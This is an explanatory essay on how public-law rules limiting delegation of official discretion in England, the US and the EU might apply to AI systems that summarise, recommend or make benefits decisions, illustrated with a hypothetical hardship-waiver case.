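# Public-law limits on delegated discretion as a model for limiting AI decision-making

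## Discretion, delegation and AI in public decisions

Public law governs what ministers, agencies, local councils and other public bodies may do. Much of it concerns discretion, a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes by judgment. Courts have developed rules on when the holder of such a power may let someone else exercise it, how far the holder may commit in advance to using it in a certain way, and when the holder must give reasons. Judges made those rules with people in mind, such as ministers, civil servants, committees and outside advisers. Public bodies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare, propose and sometimes make decisions, and nobody has settled how much of the older law applies to AI.

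The Law Commission's *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025) identifies gaps in the law of England and Wales on automated decision-making by public bodies. The Commission, an official body that recommends reforms, points out that public law developed to hold human officials to account. Even the basic question of whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function remains unanswered. The Commission considers that creating a coherent legal framework could reasonably count as "the most significant current challenge in public law". The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced a similar review and noted that the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on such decision-making.

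### A power to waive a debt

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a statute requires a benefits agency to recover any overpayment, but says the agency's Director "may waive recovery in cases of hardship". The agency has paid a claimant, Ms Reed, at the wrong rate for eight months, and she owes £1,840.

The size of the debt is a matter of duty. The dates and the correct rate yield one figure, and an official who arrives at another has made a mistake. Whether to waive the debt is a matter of discretion, because the word "may" leaves that choice to the Director. Ms Reed has a low wage, some savings, and a child whose hospital appointments cost her a day's pay every fortnight. Two equally careful officials might disagree, one waiving the debt and the other refusing because of her savings, and either decision could be lawful.

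Deciding what counts as "hardship" also requires judgment, but of a different kind. If the legislature had written "must waive", the Director would have no choice after finding hardship, but would still have to judge whether Ms Reed's circumstances amount to it. Statutes contain many such terms. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) gives "of good character" and "danger to the community" as examples. An agency that wants to automate a task therefore cannot tell from the word "must" alone how much judgment the task requires.

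Legislatures grant broad discretion because they cannot foresee every case. A fixed list of hardships would miss a broken boiler or a funeral in another country. Sales explains that, in return for this flexibility, the holder of the power should consider individual circumstances and be prepared to depart from policy where a case calls for it.

The statute also names the Director as the holder of the power, which gives both Ms Reed and the legislature someone to hold responsible. No director of a large agency studies every file, so courts have had to work out when a named holder may rely on other people, and on which people.

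### What judicial review examines

If the Director refuses, Ms Reed can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best decision. Sales groups the usual English grounds for review under three heads. Illegality means that the Director went outside the limits of the power, for instance by granting a waiver to someone the statute excludes. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". Procedural impropriety concerns how the Director reached the decision, and covers having a personal stake in the outcome or failing to hear from the right people. Irrationality means that the refusal falls outside the range of reasonable responses, which is hard to show. In some cases English courts also ask whether a decision was proportionate.

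Some more specific requirements are directly relevant to AI. The Director must weigh the considerations the statute makes relevant, disregard irrelevant ones, and use the power for its proper purpose. The Director may not hand the decision to someone without authority to make it, or apply a policy so rigidly that Ms Reed's case gets no real consideration. An agency can breach any of these requirements and still reach an outcome that most people would think fair.

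A successful claimant usually gets a fresh decision, not the waiver itself. The procedure is short and mostly on paper. Claimants must apply promptly, and within three months at the latest, although a court can extend the time. Courts seldom hear witnesses or order an agency to hand over documents. They rely instead on the agency's duty to explain the relevant facts fully, known as the duty of candour. These arrangements suit a dispute about one refusal letter but are less suited to a software error, which, as Sales warns, can rapidly recur across a large number of cases.

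Courts in the United States, Australia and Canada classify the grounds of judicial review differently and defer to agencies to different degrees, but they too generally separate the lawfulness of a decision from its merits.

### Where AI enters a decision

An agency could give AI three quite different jobs in Ms Reed's case.

It could use AI to gather or summarise material. The system retrieves the payment records, transcribes Ms Reed's telephone call and condenses forty pages of letters into one. An official then decides from that page. This is often harmless, but if the summary omits the hospital appointments, the official never weighs them. Ms Reed may then have a claim that the Director ignored a relevant consideration, even though nobody asked the AI to decide anything.

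A public body could also have an AI system recommend an outcome, by producing a score, a draft or a proposed result that a human should weigh before deciding. Sales mentions a British example, the Home Office's "visa streaming" tool, which graded visa applications by risk. The ratings significantly affected what happened to the applications.

The system could also make the decision itself. In an automated decision, a computer system produces the result with no meaningful human involvement in the individual case, so Ms Reed's refusal letter would go out before any official had considered her file. Someone may still supervise from a distance by checking monthly totals and complaints. Sales describes that person as "over the loop", whereas an official "in the loop" takes an active part in each case. Both Sales and the Law Commission use "automated decision-making" more broadly, to include systems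 that only assist a human.

Whether an AI tool counts as advising on a decision or making it can depend on who defines the terms, and on a few words in a reporting rule. US federal agencies must flag their more consequential AI uses. Until 2025 the test was whether a system's output served to "control or significantly influence" an outcome; the Trump administration changed it to whether the output is "the principal basis" for one. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, matched entries from before and after the change and found 32 uses that had lost their flag, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision.

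### Fixed rules, scores and language models

What a system can take into account depends on how its makers built it.

The simplest kind is a fixed rule-based program. A programmer writes the conditions for a waiver, such as monthly income below one figure and savings below another. The program gives identical entries the same result, and anyone with access to the rules can trace why it refused. It cannot use a fact that the form has no box for. Ms Reed's lost pay might be recorded as lower income, but the program could not take into account why she lost it.

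A statistical score is based on past data. Developers might take ten years of waiver decisions and fit a model that estimates how likely officials were to grant a waiver to someone with Ms Reed's income, age and payment history. Sales explains that in the traditional version, people choose the variables and can identify the weight of each. Learning algorithms find patterns themselves, and their results do not tie the outcome to particular variables. Either way, the score is based on how officials treated people who resemble Ms Reed on the recorded measures, and it reproduces their past practice, including their mistakes.

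Language models work on text. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, classes them as foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it work through several steps. It might open the file, find the letter about the hospital, compare it with the agency's guidance, draft a question to Ms Reed and continue when she replies. It can pick up the child's illness from a sentence in a letter, even if the form has no box for it.

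This difference matters for the law because many legal objections to automation assume the older systems. Sales describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria, or a single statistical model, uniformly to every case, and doubts that they allow individual consideration. That description is fair for fixed programs and scores, but it poorly fits an agent that can respond to an unusual letter. In November 2025, Sales also considered AI ill-suited to evaluative judgments such as good character, but added "certainly at the moment".

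Flexibility also has drawbacks. The Director can list in advance every fact that could change a fixed program's result, but nobody can do this for a language model. Two letters that state the same facts in different words may lead to different outcomes, and a new version of the model may treat both differently again. The model can also use only the records and tools that the agency has connected to it. Even if the model can take a fact into account, it may not give that fact the weight the statute requires, and the legislature entrusted that weighing to the Director.

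### How far governments use AI

The published figures count systems and projects, not decisions. One entry may be a trial in a single office or a tool used on every claim an agency receives, so the totals give only a rough sense of scale.

The American count is the most detailed. In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, and that the total grew 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings puts the growth at 69%, which fits the larger 2024 total of roughly 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the increase probably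 came from both new uses and fuller disclosure, "and also NASA", which alone reported 425 uses.

Many of these systems streamline back-office work, and most make no decisions like the one on Ms Reed's debt. Brookings counts 445 uses, about 12% of the total, that agencies classed as high-impact, meaning that AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies had omitted some of the risk information that OMB requires. Contractors were involved in building 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the developer.

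OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify their use of common commercial products in general terms instead of itemising them in the inventory, unless a particular use is high-impact. It exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from that certification.

Britain has no equivalent total. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, in 74 uses. Since then the main source has been a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The technology minister Ian Murray (2026) said in *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, that it covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's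 *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Departments were catching up on a new obligation in those months, so the increase is weak evidence of how fast use grew. Murray acknowledged in a second answer that no single mechanism counts every tool in use. A legal charity, the Public Law Project, keeps its own register and had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025.

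New Zealand's latest official survey, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, found 545 use cases in 59 organisations, up from 272 in the previous survey. Only 167 were in operation, though that was three times as many as before. Agentic AI already ranked third among the technologies in use, ahead of machine learning.

Some AI use in government is probably not recorded in any register. Gallagher (2026), in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong*, describes AI reaching British government through everyday office software as well as purpose-built systems. An official who asks office software to summarise a hardship file changes how the agency prepares a decision, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

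### Judgment handed over in small steps

Public bodies have good reasons to go further. Sales expects automation to make decisions faster and cheaper, and also to benefit the rule of law. When an agency makes a very large number of decisions, no official can check a new one against all the earlier ones, but a computer system can. Human officials also act on whim, sometimes without noticing.

Suppose Ms Reed's agency begins by having the system write summaries. They save time, so the agency adds recommendations. Officials accept nearly all of them, so the agency lets the system grant small waivers without review, and later lets it refuse them. The hardship team shrinks, and after some years few of its staff have ever decided a difficult case. The statute has not changed and still gives the power to the Director.

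Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces human work and judgment in small steps, without a sudden takeover. Each step may be lawful and sensible on its own. The concern is their combined effect, and whether people could still reverse it.

Public law has long dealt with a smaller version of this problem, in which a minister's authority gradually passes to officials, advisers or contractors. Its rules might transfer well to AI. They might be too weak, since courts usually examine one decision at a time and only after someone complains. Or they might be so effective that they keep people in charge of decisions that machines would make better. The open question is whether rules made for human delegates can keep authority where the legislature placed it if institutions hand over judgment in small steps.

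## When a public power may be passed to someone else

The statute in Ms Reed's case gives the waiver power to the Director, who cannot read every file. Delegation means letting someone else exercise a power one holds. When the holder received the power from a legislature, as the Director did, lawyers call passing it on subdelegation. They start from the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"). The legislature entrusted the choice to the Director, so the Director may not entrust it to somebody else without the legislature's permission.

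Most government departments could not work if courts applied the maxim literally. John Willis, a Canadian law professor, argued in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (1943) that the maxim is only a presumption about what the legislature intended. A court begins by reading the word "personally" into the statute, after the name of whoever holds the power. If the statute's language, scope or purpose indicates otherwise, the court reads in "or any person authorized by it" instead.

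Willis gave several reasons for starting from the presumption that the official named in a statute must act personally. Courts do not add permissions to a statute without good grounds. An official who interferes with someone's rights must point to legal authority for doing so, and a statute that authorises one official does not authorise another. Naming a person also suggests that the legislature wanted that person's abilities. Willis thought this reason strong when someone names a trustee in a will, but weak when a statute names the "Minister of Justice", since everyone knows that "an unknown underling" will do the work.

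Courts therefore weigh the value of the named person's own judgment against the need to let government work in its usual way. In 1880 English judges decided that a food inspector did not have to visit a shop in person to buy a sample, because inspectors had many other duties and requiring personal visits would have made a useful Act less effective. In the 1930s a court refused to let the General Medical Council leave the discipline of dentists to its executive committee, although the statute allowed the council to act through such a committee. The judge considered the power too important to the dentist and the profession to delegate. Willis admitted that such results are hard to predict, but observed that courts had mostly let modern government bodies delegate.

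An authority can rely heavily on another body without delegating. Willis's test was whether the authority keeps enough control over each use of the power to be said "to direct its own mind to it". A county council that licensed cinemas on condition that they showed only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors had delegated its power, unless it reserved a right to dispense with the condition. Willis also distinguished between ways of "approving" an officer's decisions. An authority had delegated if it let the officer decide independently and received only a quarterly count of cases, but not if it ratified a particular decision afterwards, even without looking into it. A court following these cases might require very little thought from the authority, provided that the authority formally kept the final decision.

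### The port manager's suspensions

In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), one of the strictest English decisions on delegation, the Court of Appeal struck down punishments that the wrong person had imposed. The case began in April 1950 with a dispute over a cargo of sugar. A group of London lightermen, who carried cargo between ship and shore on barges, refused orders to work new hours on the steamship *Baron Renfrew*. Their employer reported them, and they were suspended for seven days without pay.

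The dock work scheme gave the power to suspend to a local board, on which workers and employers were equally represented. The board had left every punishment short of summary dismissal to its port manager, Mr Hogger, as under the wartime rules. In October 1947 one member proposed disciplinary sub-committees, arguing that officials should not hold this power. The chairman thought the board could not practicably do everything itself. The members agreed to keep the old arrangement and receive weekly reports, but the board did not meet every week, and the reports it received summarised action already taken. Hogger suspended the lightermen before their explanations reached the office.

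All three appeal judges held that the suspensions had no legal effect. The scheme did not expressly allow the board to delegate discipline. It did allow the board to delegate duties concerning the registers of workers and employers, and Lord Justice Romer inferred from that single permission that the drafters intended no others.

The board argued that its workload justified the delegation. The trial judge had accepted that argument and put the number at about 2,000 cases a year, while Lord Justice Romer recorded more than 20,000. Neither figure persuaded the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Denning suggested that two members, one from each side, could handle cases for a week at a time. Romer pointed out that the cases which ended in punishment took Hogger about two days a week, and that the board could add members if necessary.

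Nobody questioned Hogger's ability or good faith. Romer objected that the workers had a right to the judgment of the board itself, however well the manager performed. Equal representation on the board protected them in a way that one official could not.

Denning reasoned that the board could not ratify what Hogger had done afterwards, because it had no power to authorise him in advance. The appeal tribunal's decision to uphold the suspensions did not make them valid either, because the tribunal could only confirm or reject a valid order, and there was none. This is stricter on the delegator than Willis's example of uninformed approval, in which the law did not require the authority to make the original decision itself.

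The lightermen discovered who had really suspended them only shortly before the trial, about two and a half years after the suspension. They found out from the board's minutes, which they obtained because they had brought an ordinary action with disclosure of documents. Denning noted that the usual procedure for challenging a tribunal offered no such disclosure. If the lightermen had used that procedure, the manager might have gone on exercising the board's power indefinitely. Modern judicial review has much the same weakness in disclosure.

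Denning and Romer relied on a distinction between judicial functions, which a body can rarely delegate, and administrative ones, which it often can. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), the House of Lords reached a similar result under the same scheme, holding that a board had wrongly left a worker's dismissal to a disciplinary committee. But Lord Somervell warned against relying on the labels, because some administrative duties, such as appointing a person to an office, normally cannot be delegated. He thought it better to consider the nature of the duty and the character of the person who holds it, an approach close to Willis's weighing of purposes.

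On that approach, a court would probably let the Director's staff handle ordinary hardship waivers, because the Director is not judging an accusation and the legislature gave no sign of wanting a balanced panel. The answer might change if the statute required a committee of claimants and officials to decide.

### Officials who act as the minister

Central government follows a more generous rule, which comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A company objected that a civil servant had ordered the wartime requisition of its factory, although the regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works. The minister responsible had not considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the order.

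Under what lawyers now call the Carltona principle, a department's officials may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, and their acts count as the minister's own. Lord Greene, the senior judge, gave two justifications. The first was practical, since ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, and departments had issued thousands of requisitions. The second was constitutional, since the minister must answer to Parliament for what officials do in the minister's name and for choosing an official too junior to do the work competently.

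Under the *Carltona* principle, an official's decision is legally the minister's decision. The UK Supreme Court pointed out in *R (Bourgass) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015) that this is not strictly delegation, because a delegate normally acts in his or her own name.

*Bourgass* also showed that convenience alone is not enough. Prison rules allowed a governor to keep a prisoner apart from others for up to 72 hours, after which the Secretary of State had to authorise any extension. In practice, senior staff in the same prison authorised extensions. The court rejected the government's argument that under *Carltona* their decisions were the minister's, because a prison governor holds an independent office under statute. In an earlier case, Lord Bridge said that if a Home Office official tried to direct a governor's disciplinary hearing, the governor "would properly send him packing".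 A minister who cannot direct a decision has no constitutional responsibility for it, so the reason for *Carltona* does not apply.

The court also considered the purpose of the 72-hour rule, which was to protect prisoners against long isolation by bringing in someone from outside the prison. The rule would give little protection if the prison's own managers could grant the extension.

Ms Reed's Director may hold a statutory office instead of working inside a minister's department, in which case Carltona does not apply automatically. But English courts have extended a similar rule to chief constables, who also hold independent office, according to Illingworth's essay on Carltona and automation, *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*. Illingworth also cites a 1991 deportation case in which Lord Griffiths required that the official be "of suitable seniority" and someone for whom the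 Home Secretary accepted responsibility. The Director could probably rely on experienced hardship officers, but would find it harder to defend a decision by a temporary clerk on their first day.

A minister must make some decisions personally. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered the detention without trial of Gerry Adams, later the president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The legislation allowed the Secretary of State to order a suspect's detention, and a separate paragraph required either the Secretary of State or a junior minister to sign the order. A junior minister signed the order against Adams in July 1973. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had personally considered the case. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted both times. The Supreme Court quashed the convictions 45 years later because the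 original order was invalid.

Lord Kerr relied partly on the separation between making an order and signing it. He also thought Parliament would naturally want the Secretary of State personally to decide whether to hold someone without trial, perhaps indefinitely. The workload would have been manageable, since Merlyn Rees, Secretary of State in the government that took office in March 1974, personally considered every such order. Kerr contrasted this with an earlier case in which judges had let junior ministers fix the minimum terms of life prisoners. Those prisoners had at least been tried, and ministers had considered 274 such cases in 1990 alone.

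Kerr's wider remarks were more controversial than the result. He provisionally thought that courts should not presume that Carltona applies, but should examine the legislation's framework and language and how grave the consequences of the power are. Illingworth objects that officials cannot tell in advance which decisions a court will later find grave enough to require a minister, and predicts that cautious departments will send too many decisions to ministers. In *Escape from Carltona?* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020), Paul Daly considers the decision consistent with the earlier cases.

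The government agrees with the critics. In a statement to the UK Parliament in November 2025, it called the ruling on Carltona erroneous and said that two clauses of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would correct it retrospectively for detention orders. *Tuesday 19th May 2026* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of debate, shows a minister still arguing for that change. The clauses concern only one kind of order, so even if Parliament passes them, courts could still weigh gravity when they interpret other statutes.

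### What the delegator keeps

Someone who lawfully delegates a power does not lose it. The leading English authority is *Huth v Clarke* (1890), in which the executive committee of a local authority had passed certain powers to a sub-committee, as the statute allowed. The committee then used the powers itself, and the court held that it could. As Willis recounts, Mr Justice Wills explained that delegation "does not imply a parting with powers" by the person who grants it.

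A Director who lawfully lets a regional office decide waivers can therefore take Ms Reed's file back and decide it. The rule protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker, because the person it named can always step in. But the rule does not excuse an unauthorised delegation. Willis was clear that an arrangement is still delegation when the delegate is under general supervision, so a court must still find permission for it in the statute.

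*Huth v Clarke* settles only that a delegator keeps the legal right to use the power. The judges did not have to consider a committee that had lost the staff or knowledge to do the work. Such a committee might keep the right but be unable to use it in practice.

### Subordinates and outsiders in American law

American courts ask more directly whether the delegate belongs to the agency. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency action.

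Congress had required established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors in certain circumstances. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide whether competitors would be impaired without access to a given part. For some equipment, it left much of that decision to state utility commissions, which would examine conditions market by market. According to a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, the rules that were struck down covered mass-market switching, which routes ordinary customers' calls, and certain dedicated transport facilities, which carry traffic between parts of a network.

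The statute neither allowed nor prohibited this arrangement. Stephenson (2023), who was a law clerk at the time, recalls in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that the earlier cases were "a confusing mess", since some forbade such delegations and others seemed to accept them. Judge Stephen Williams's opinion clarified the law by applying opposite presumptions to subordinates and outsiders. Courts presume that an agency may let its subordinates exercise a power Congress has given it, unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. To pass the power to an outsider, the agency must show that Congress authorised it to do so.

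The D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's delegation to state commissions because they were outsiders to the agency, even though they were public bodies with expertise in telephone markets. The court reasoned that an agency plainly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, but when an outsider decides, it is harder for the public to know whom to blame. Outsiders may also have goals different from the agency's.

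An agency may still use outside help. It may make another body's consent a reasonable condition of its own approval, as when the Interior Department requires a tribe's agreement before granting a right of way across tribal land. It may ask outsiders to gather facts. It may also take their advice, including on policy, as long as it makes the final decision itself. The court added that an agency does not meet this condition by rubber-stamping an outsider's decision and calling it advice, or by vaguely asserting that it has the final say.

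Ms Reed's agency could therefore pay a company to collect her wage slips and hospital letters, and could ask it whether the debt would cause hardship. But the agency could not let the company refuse the waiver unless the legislature had authorised that.

### Private bodies under public control

The D.C. Circuit was interpreting what Congress had authorised, but a separate constitutional rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits what Congress may authorise. It allows a private body to assist a public agency only if the body stays subordinate to that agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two disputes over coal.

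In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours for the whole district. Smaller producers had to follow terms their competitors had agreed to. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and struck it down because the people given the power had business interests that might conflict with those of the people they regulated.

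Congress revised the scheme so that regional boards of producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement. The producers still had an interest in the result and did much of the work, but the commission had authority over them.

The Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that helps make service affordable. A private nonprofit corporation estimates the fund's expenses and projects the companies' revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set the contribution rate. The challengers argued that the FCC simply approved whatever the corporation sent it. The Court answered that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because the recommendations could not take effect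 without it. It also pointed out that the FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections.

That sets a lower standard than the D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber stamps. The two are compatible because the first concerns how much control the Constitution requires, while the second concerns what a court will presume Congress allowed. But an agency that approves everything now has a strong answer to the constitutional objection.

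In *Consumers' Research*, nothing took effect until the agency acted. Horseracing has produced a harder case. A federal statute lets a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, propose national rules on doping and track safety and help enforce them under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The corporation can open an investigation, impose a fine and go to court without asking the FTC first. A person it punishes can then seek review by an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within an agency, and potentially by the FTC itself.

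Two federal appeals courts disagree on whether this review makes the corporation subordinate. The Fifth Circuit held that it does not, because review at the "tail-end" left the private corporation in charge of enforcement. A penalty takes effect as soon as the corporation decides, unless the FTC or the judge chooses to suspend it. Under the statute, the FTC cannot overrule the corporation's decisions about whom to investigate or charge. A trainer facing a costly investigation may settle before any public official looks at the case.

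The Sixth Circuit found the arrangement acceptable because a sanctioned person can obtain review, and because the FTC could write rules tightening its control. It could, for example, require the corporation to seek permission before every enforcement action. This argument relies partly on a power that the FTC has not fully used. The court's task was also narrower than judging the scheme in general, because the challengers had attacked the whole statute. They had to prove that no application of it could be valid, so the court needed to identify only one that was.

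The Fifth Circuit better accounts for what happens to people before the agency reviews a contractor's decision. If a contractor could deduct £1,840 from Ms Reed's benefits on Monday and the agency could restore it in June, she would have lived without the money until then, even though the agency had the final say. But requiring approval at every stage would defeat much of the purpose of using outside investigators, and an agency can supervise them through general rules instead. Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court to decide, and their requests were pending when the Congressional Research Service reported on them in September 2026.

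### How much guidance a legislature must give

Two further American tests concern the earlier step, in which Congress gives a power to an agency in the first place.

Under the intelligible principle test, when Congress grants an agency discretion, it must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The Supreme Court has applied the test generously. It has upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices and has rarely struck down a statute for failing the test. A power to waive debts "in cases of hardship" would pass easily. The guidance is loose, but the Director knows what the power is for and could not use it to reward friends.

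The major questions doctrine applies to agencies that claim very large powers. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide certain questions of vast economic and political significance. The agency had read an old provision on pollution as allowing it to push electricity generation away from coal nationwide. A statute might therefore contain enough guidance to satisfy the intelligible principle test and still be too vague to authorise what the agency wants to do.

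*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) is an example involving waivers. A statute let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" rules on student loans in an emergency, and the Secretary relied on it for a plan to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Court held that the statute did not authorize the plan, and drew support from the major questions cases. A single waiver for someone like Ms Reed would not raise the issue, but the doctrine would matter if the Director declared that everyone in the country was in hardship.

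Neither test settles who inside or outside the agency may use the power. They are relevant here because vague instructions weaken control at every level of delegation. An agency with few limits on its own discretion has few limits to pass on to a delegate.

### The European line between execution and policy

In European Union law, whether a power may be delegated depends more on how much discretion the delegate receives. The rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had set up a system in which steel producers paid contributions to keep down the cost of imported scrap, and it had two private bodies run the system. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment.

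The Court of Justice held that an institution may give an outside body clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria it has set. The institution then still makes the important choices. It may not give the outside body discretion broad enough to make economic policy, because that body's choices would then replace its own. The court was also concerned about the balance of powers between the institutions, a balance the treaty had created partly to protect companies such as Meroni.

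The High Authority had kept a right to refuse approval of the private bodies' decisions. The court found this insufficient because the discretion the Authority had delegated was too wide. *Meroni* is stricter on this point than *Consumers' Research*, where the American court was satisfied because the agency had to approve the private body's decisions.

It also objected that the delegates were not subject to duties that bound the High Authority, including the duties to state reasons and to publish certain information. A power could not be delegated with fewer safeguards than it originally had.

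European judges have since applied the rule more flexibly. In 2014 the Court of Justice allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies. The authority needed considerable judgment to decide whether financial markets were under threat. But the legislation specified when it could act, what it had to consider and whom it had to consult, and the court considered these conditions sufficient to limit its discretion. The authority was also a public agency created by the legislature, whereas the scrap bodies were private.

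If Ms Reed's agency were a European institution, it could clearly ask an outside body to calculate her debt, because the calculation involves no discretion. Asking that body to decide what should count as hardship nationwide would be far riskier, even if the agency could veto individual results.

### How the same arrangement would fare

Suppose the agency now hires a company to deal with waivers. English and American judges would both care why the legislature chose the Director, but they would look for the answer in different places. An English judge might compare the statute with the one in *Barnard*, where the named board's membership mattered, or with the rule in *Bourgass*, where a safeguard depended on someone from outside. If the legislature named the Director only as the head of a large organisation, staff could do the work. An American judge would ask whether the legislature authorised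 the agency to use an outsider. Both approaches assume that the delegate is a person or an organisation, and whether a machine can be a delegate at all is a separate question.

The company's instructions would matter most in Europe. If the agency told it to waive the debts of everyone earning below a fixed amount, the company would be carrying out a defined task. But that instruction would make it harder for anyone to take Ms Reed's lost pay into account, since a fixed threshold might miss it. Looser instructions would solve that problem by giving the company more of the judgment that the legislature gave the Director.

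The agency would also have to decide when it could overrule the company. It could approve each refusal before the letter went out, which *Consumers' Research* suggests would satisfy the American Constitution even if the agency gave its approval readily. It could instead wait for complaints, which would save work, but the horseracing cases leave it disputed whether that is enough. In England, Barnard's suspension shows that neither approval nor an appeal will make a refusal valid if the agency had no authority to let the company decide.

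Someone must also answer for the result. Under Carltona, the minister does, and Members of Parliament can question the minister even about a decision the minister never saw. The D.C. Circuit worried that using outside decision-makers would make it unclear who was responsible. The lightermen in *Barnard* could not tell who had decided to suspend them, because the notices carried the board's name at the top. Ms Reed would be in the same position if the company made the decision and the refusal arrived on the Director's letterhead.

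## Whether using an AI system counts as delegating

If Ms Reed's agency lets software decide who gets a waiver, a court must first settle whether the Director has delegated that power to anyone.

Lawyers have offered three answers. The first is that the software is an instrument, so the official who uses it still makes the decision. The second is that the software is comparable to a departmental official and falls under the rules that govern officials. The third is that the law recognises no decision until a human being has reached a conclusion.

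A Director who uses software only as an instrument needs no special permission, but one who puts it in an official's place must show that the statute allows it. If nobody has made a decision, Ms Reed's refusal letter may have no legal effect.

### The software as an instrument

An official who weighs a parcel does not delegate anything to the scales. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr applied similar reasoning to machine learning under American law in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They conceded that using an algorithm to decide resembles delegation, but gave three reasons why courts would probably not treat the two alike. Casale sets out and disputes those reasons in *Around the Black Box* (2021).

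Coglianese and Lehr argued that a machine has no interests of its own and optimizes for whatever objective its users specify. This matters in the United States because the Supreme Court rejected the delegation in *Carter Coal* on the ground that the delegates had conflicting interests. They added that officials keep ultimate control because they specify the algorithm, and that algorithms typically work as measuring tools, which agencies are already allowed to use.

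Casale accepts all this for ordinary algorithms but not for systems that learn from data. A learning system may rely on a correlation that nobody asked it to find. Critics of the Home Office's visa tool, for example, argued that it used nationality as a stand-in for race. Officials who choose a system's objective and data do not thereby choose how it uses the data to meet the objective. A tool that Durham police used to predict reoffending contained 4.2 million "nested and conditionally-dependent decision points". Casale concludes that a learning system, unlike a calculator carrying out steps that someone has fixed, replaces part of the official's judgment with its own inferences.

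Casale's description of learning systems as continually changing after release is overstated. Many systems stay the same, because developers train a model and then run that version until they replace it. But officials may understand an unchanging model no better than a changing one.

The argument from interests is also weaker in England than in America. In *Barnard*, the board lost even though nobody questioned the port manager's good faith.

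Whether officials keep control depends on how much of the decision their instructions settle. If the agency instructs a system to identify hardship, it only repeats the statute and leaves the meaning of hardship to the system. If the agency specifies how much weight to give income, savings and medical appointments, officials have made the choice themselves, but they have made it in advance and for everyone, which may breach the separate rule against fettering discretion.

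The argument is strongest for measurement, as an English case about breath tests shows. In *R v Skinner* (1968), a driver objected that the Home Secretary had not personally approved the type of breathalyser the police used. The Court of Appeal held that an official could give the approval. The dispute was about who had approved the device, and nobody needed to ask whether the Home Secretary had delegated anything to it. Parliament had set the legal alcohol limit, and the device detected something a blood test could check. No comparable test can establish how much hardship £1,840 would cause Ms Reed.

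### Software in the official's place

Casale argues that true delegation transfers legal responsibility along with the decision, and that software cannot bear this responsibility. Casale therefore prefers to test the use of software by the *Carltona* principle, under which the minister remains responsible.

This approach could help claimants when nobody can explain how a system reached its result. Most grounds of judicial review require a court to examine the reasoning behind a decision. A court applying *Carltona* can instead ask whether the minister was entitled to hand over this kind of decision, a question it can answer without understanding the model.

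Casale takes the limits from cases about human officials. After *Adams*, a court might allow a department to automate minor decisions but not ones with grave consequences, such as predictions of who will reoffend. A court might also examine whether the system is fit for the work. The two immigration inspectors who acted for the Home Secretary in the 1991 deportation case had 22 and 24 years' experience. Software has no length of service, so Casale suggests that consistent output might serve as a substitute. At the least, the system must not be so flawed that no reasonable minister would use it, though this test would exclude only very bad systems.

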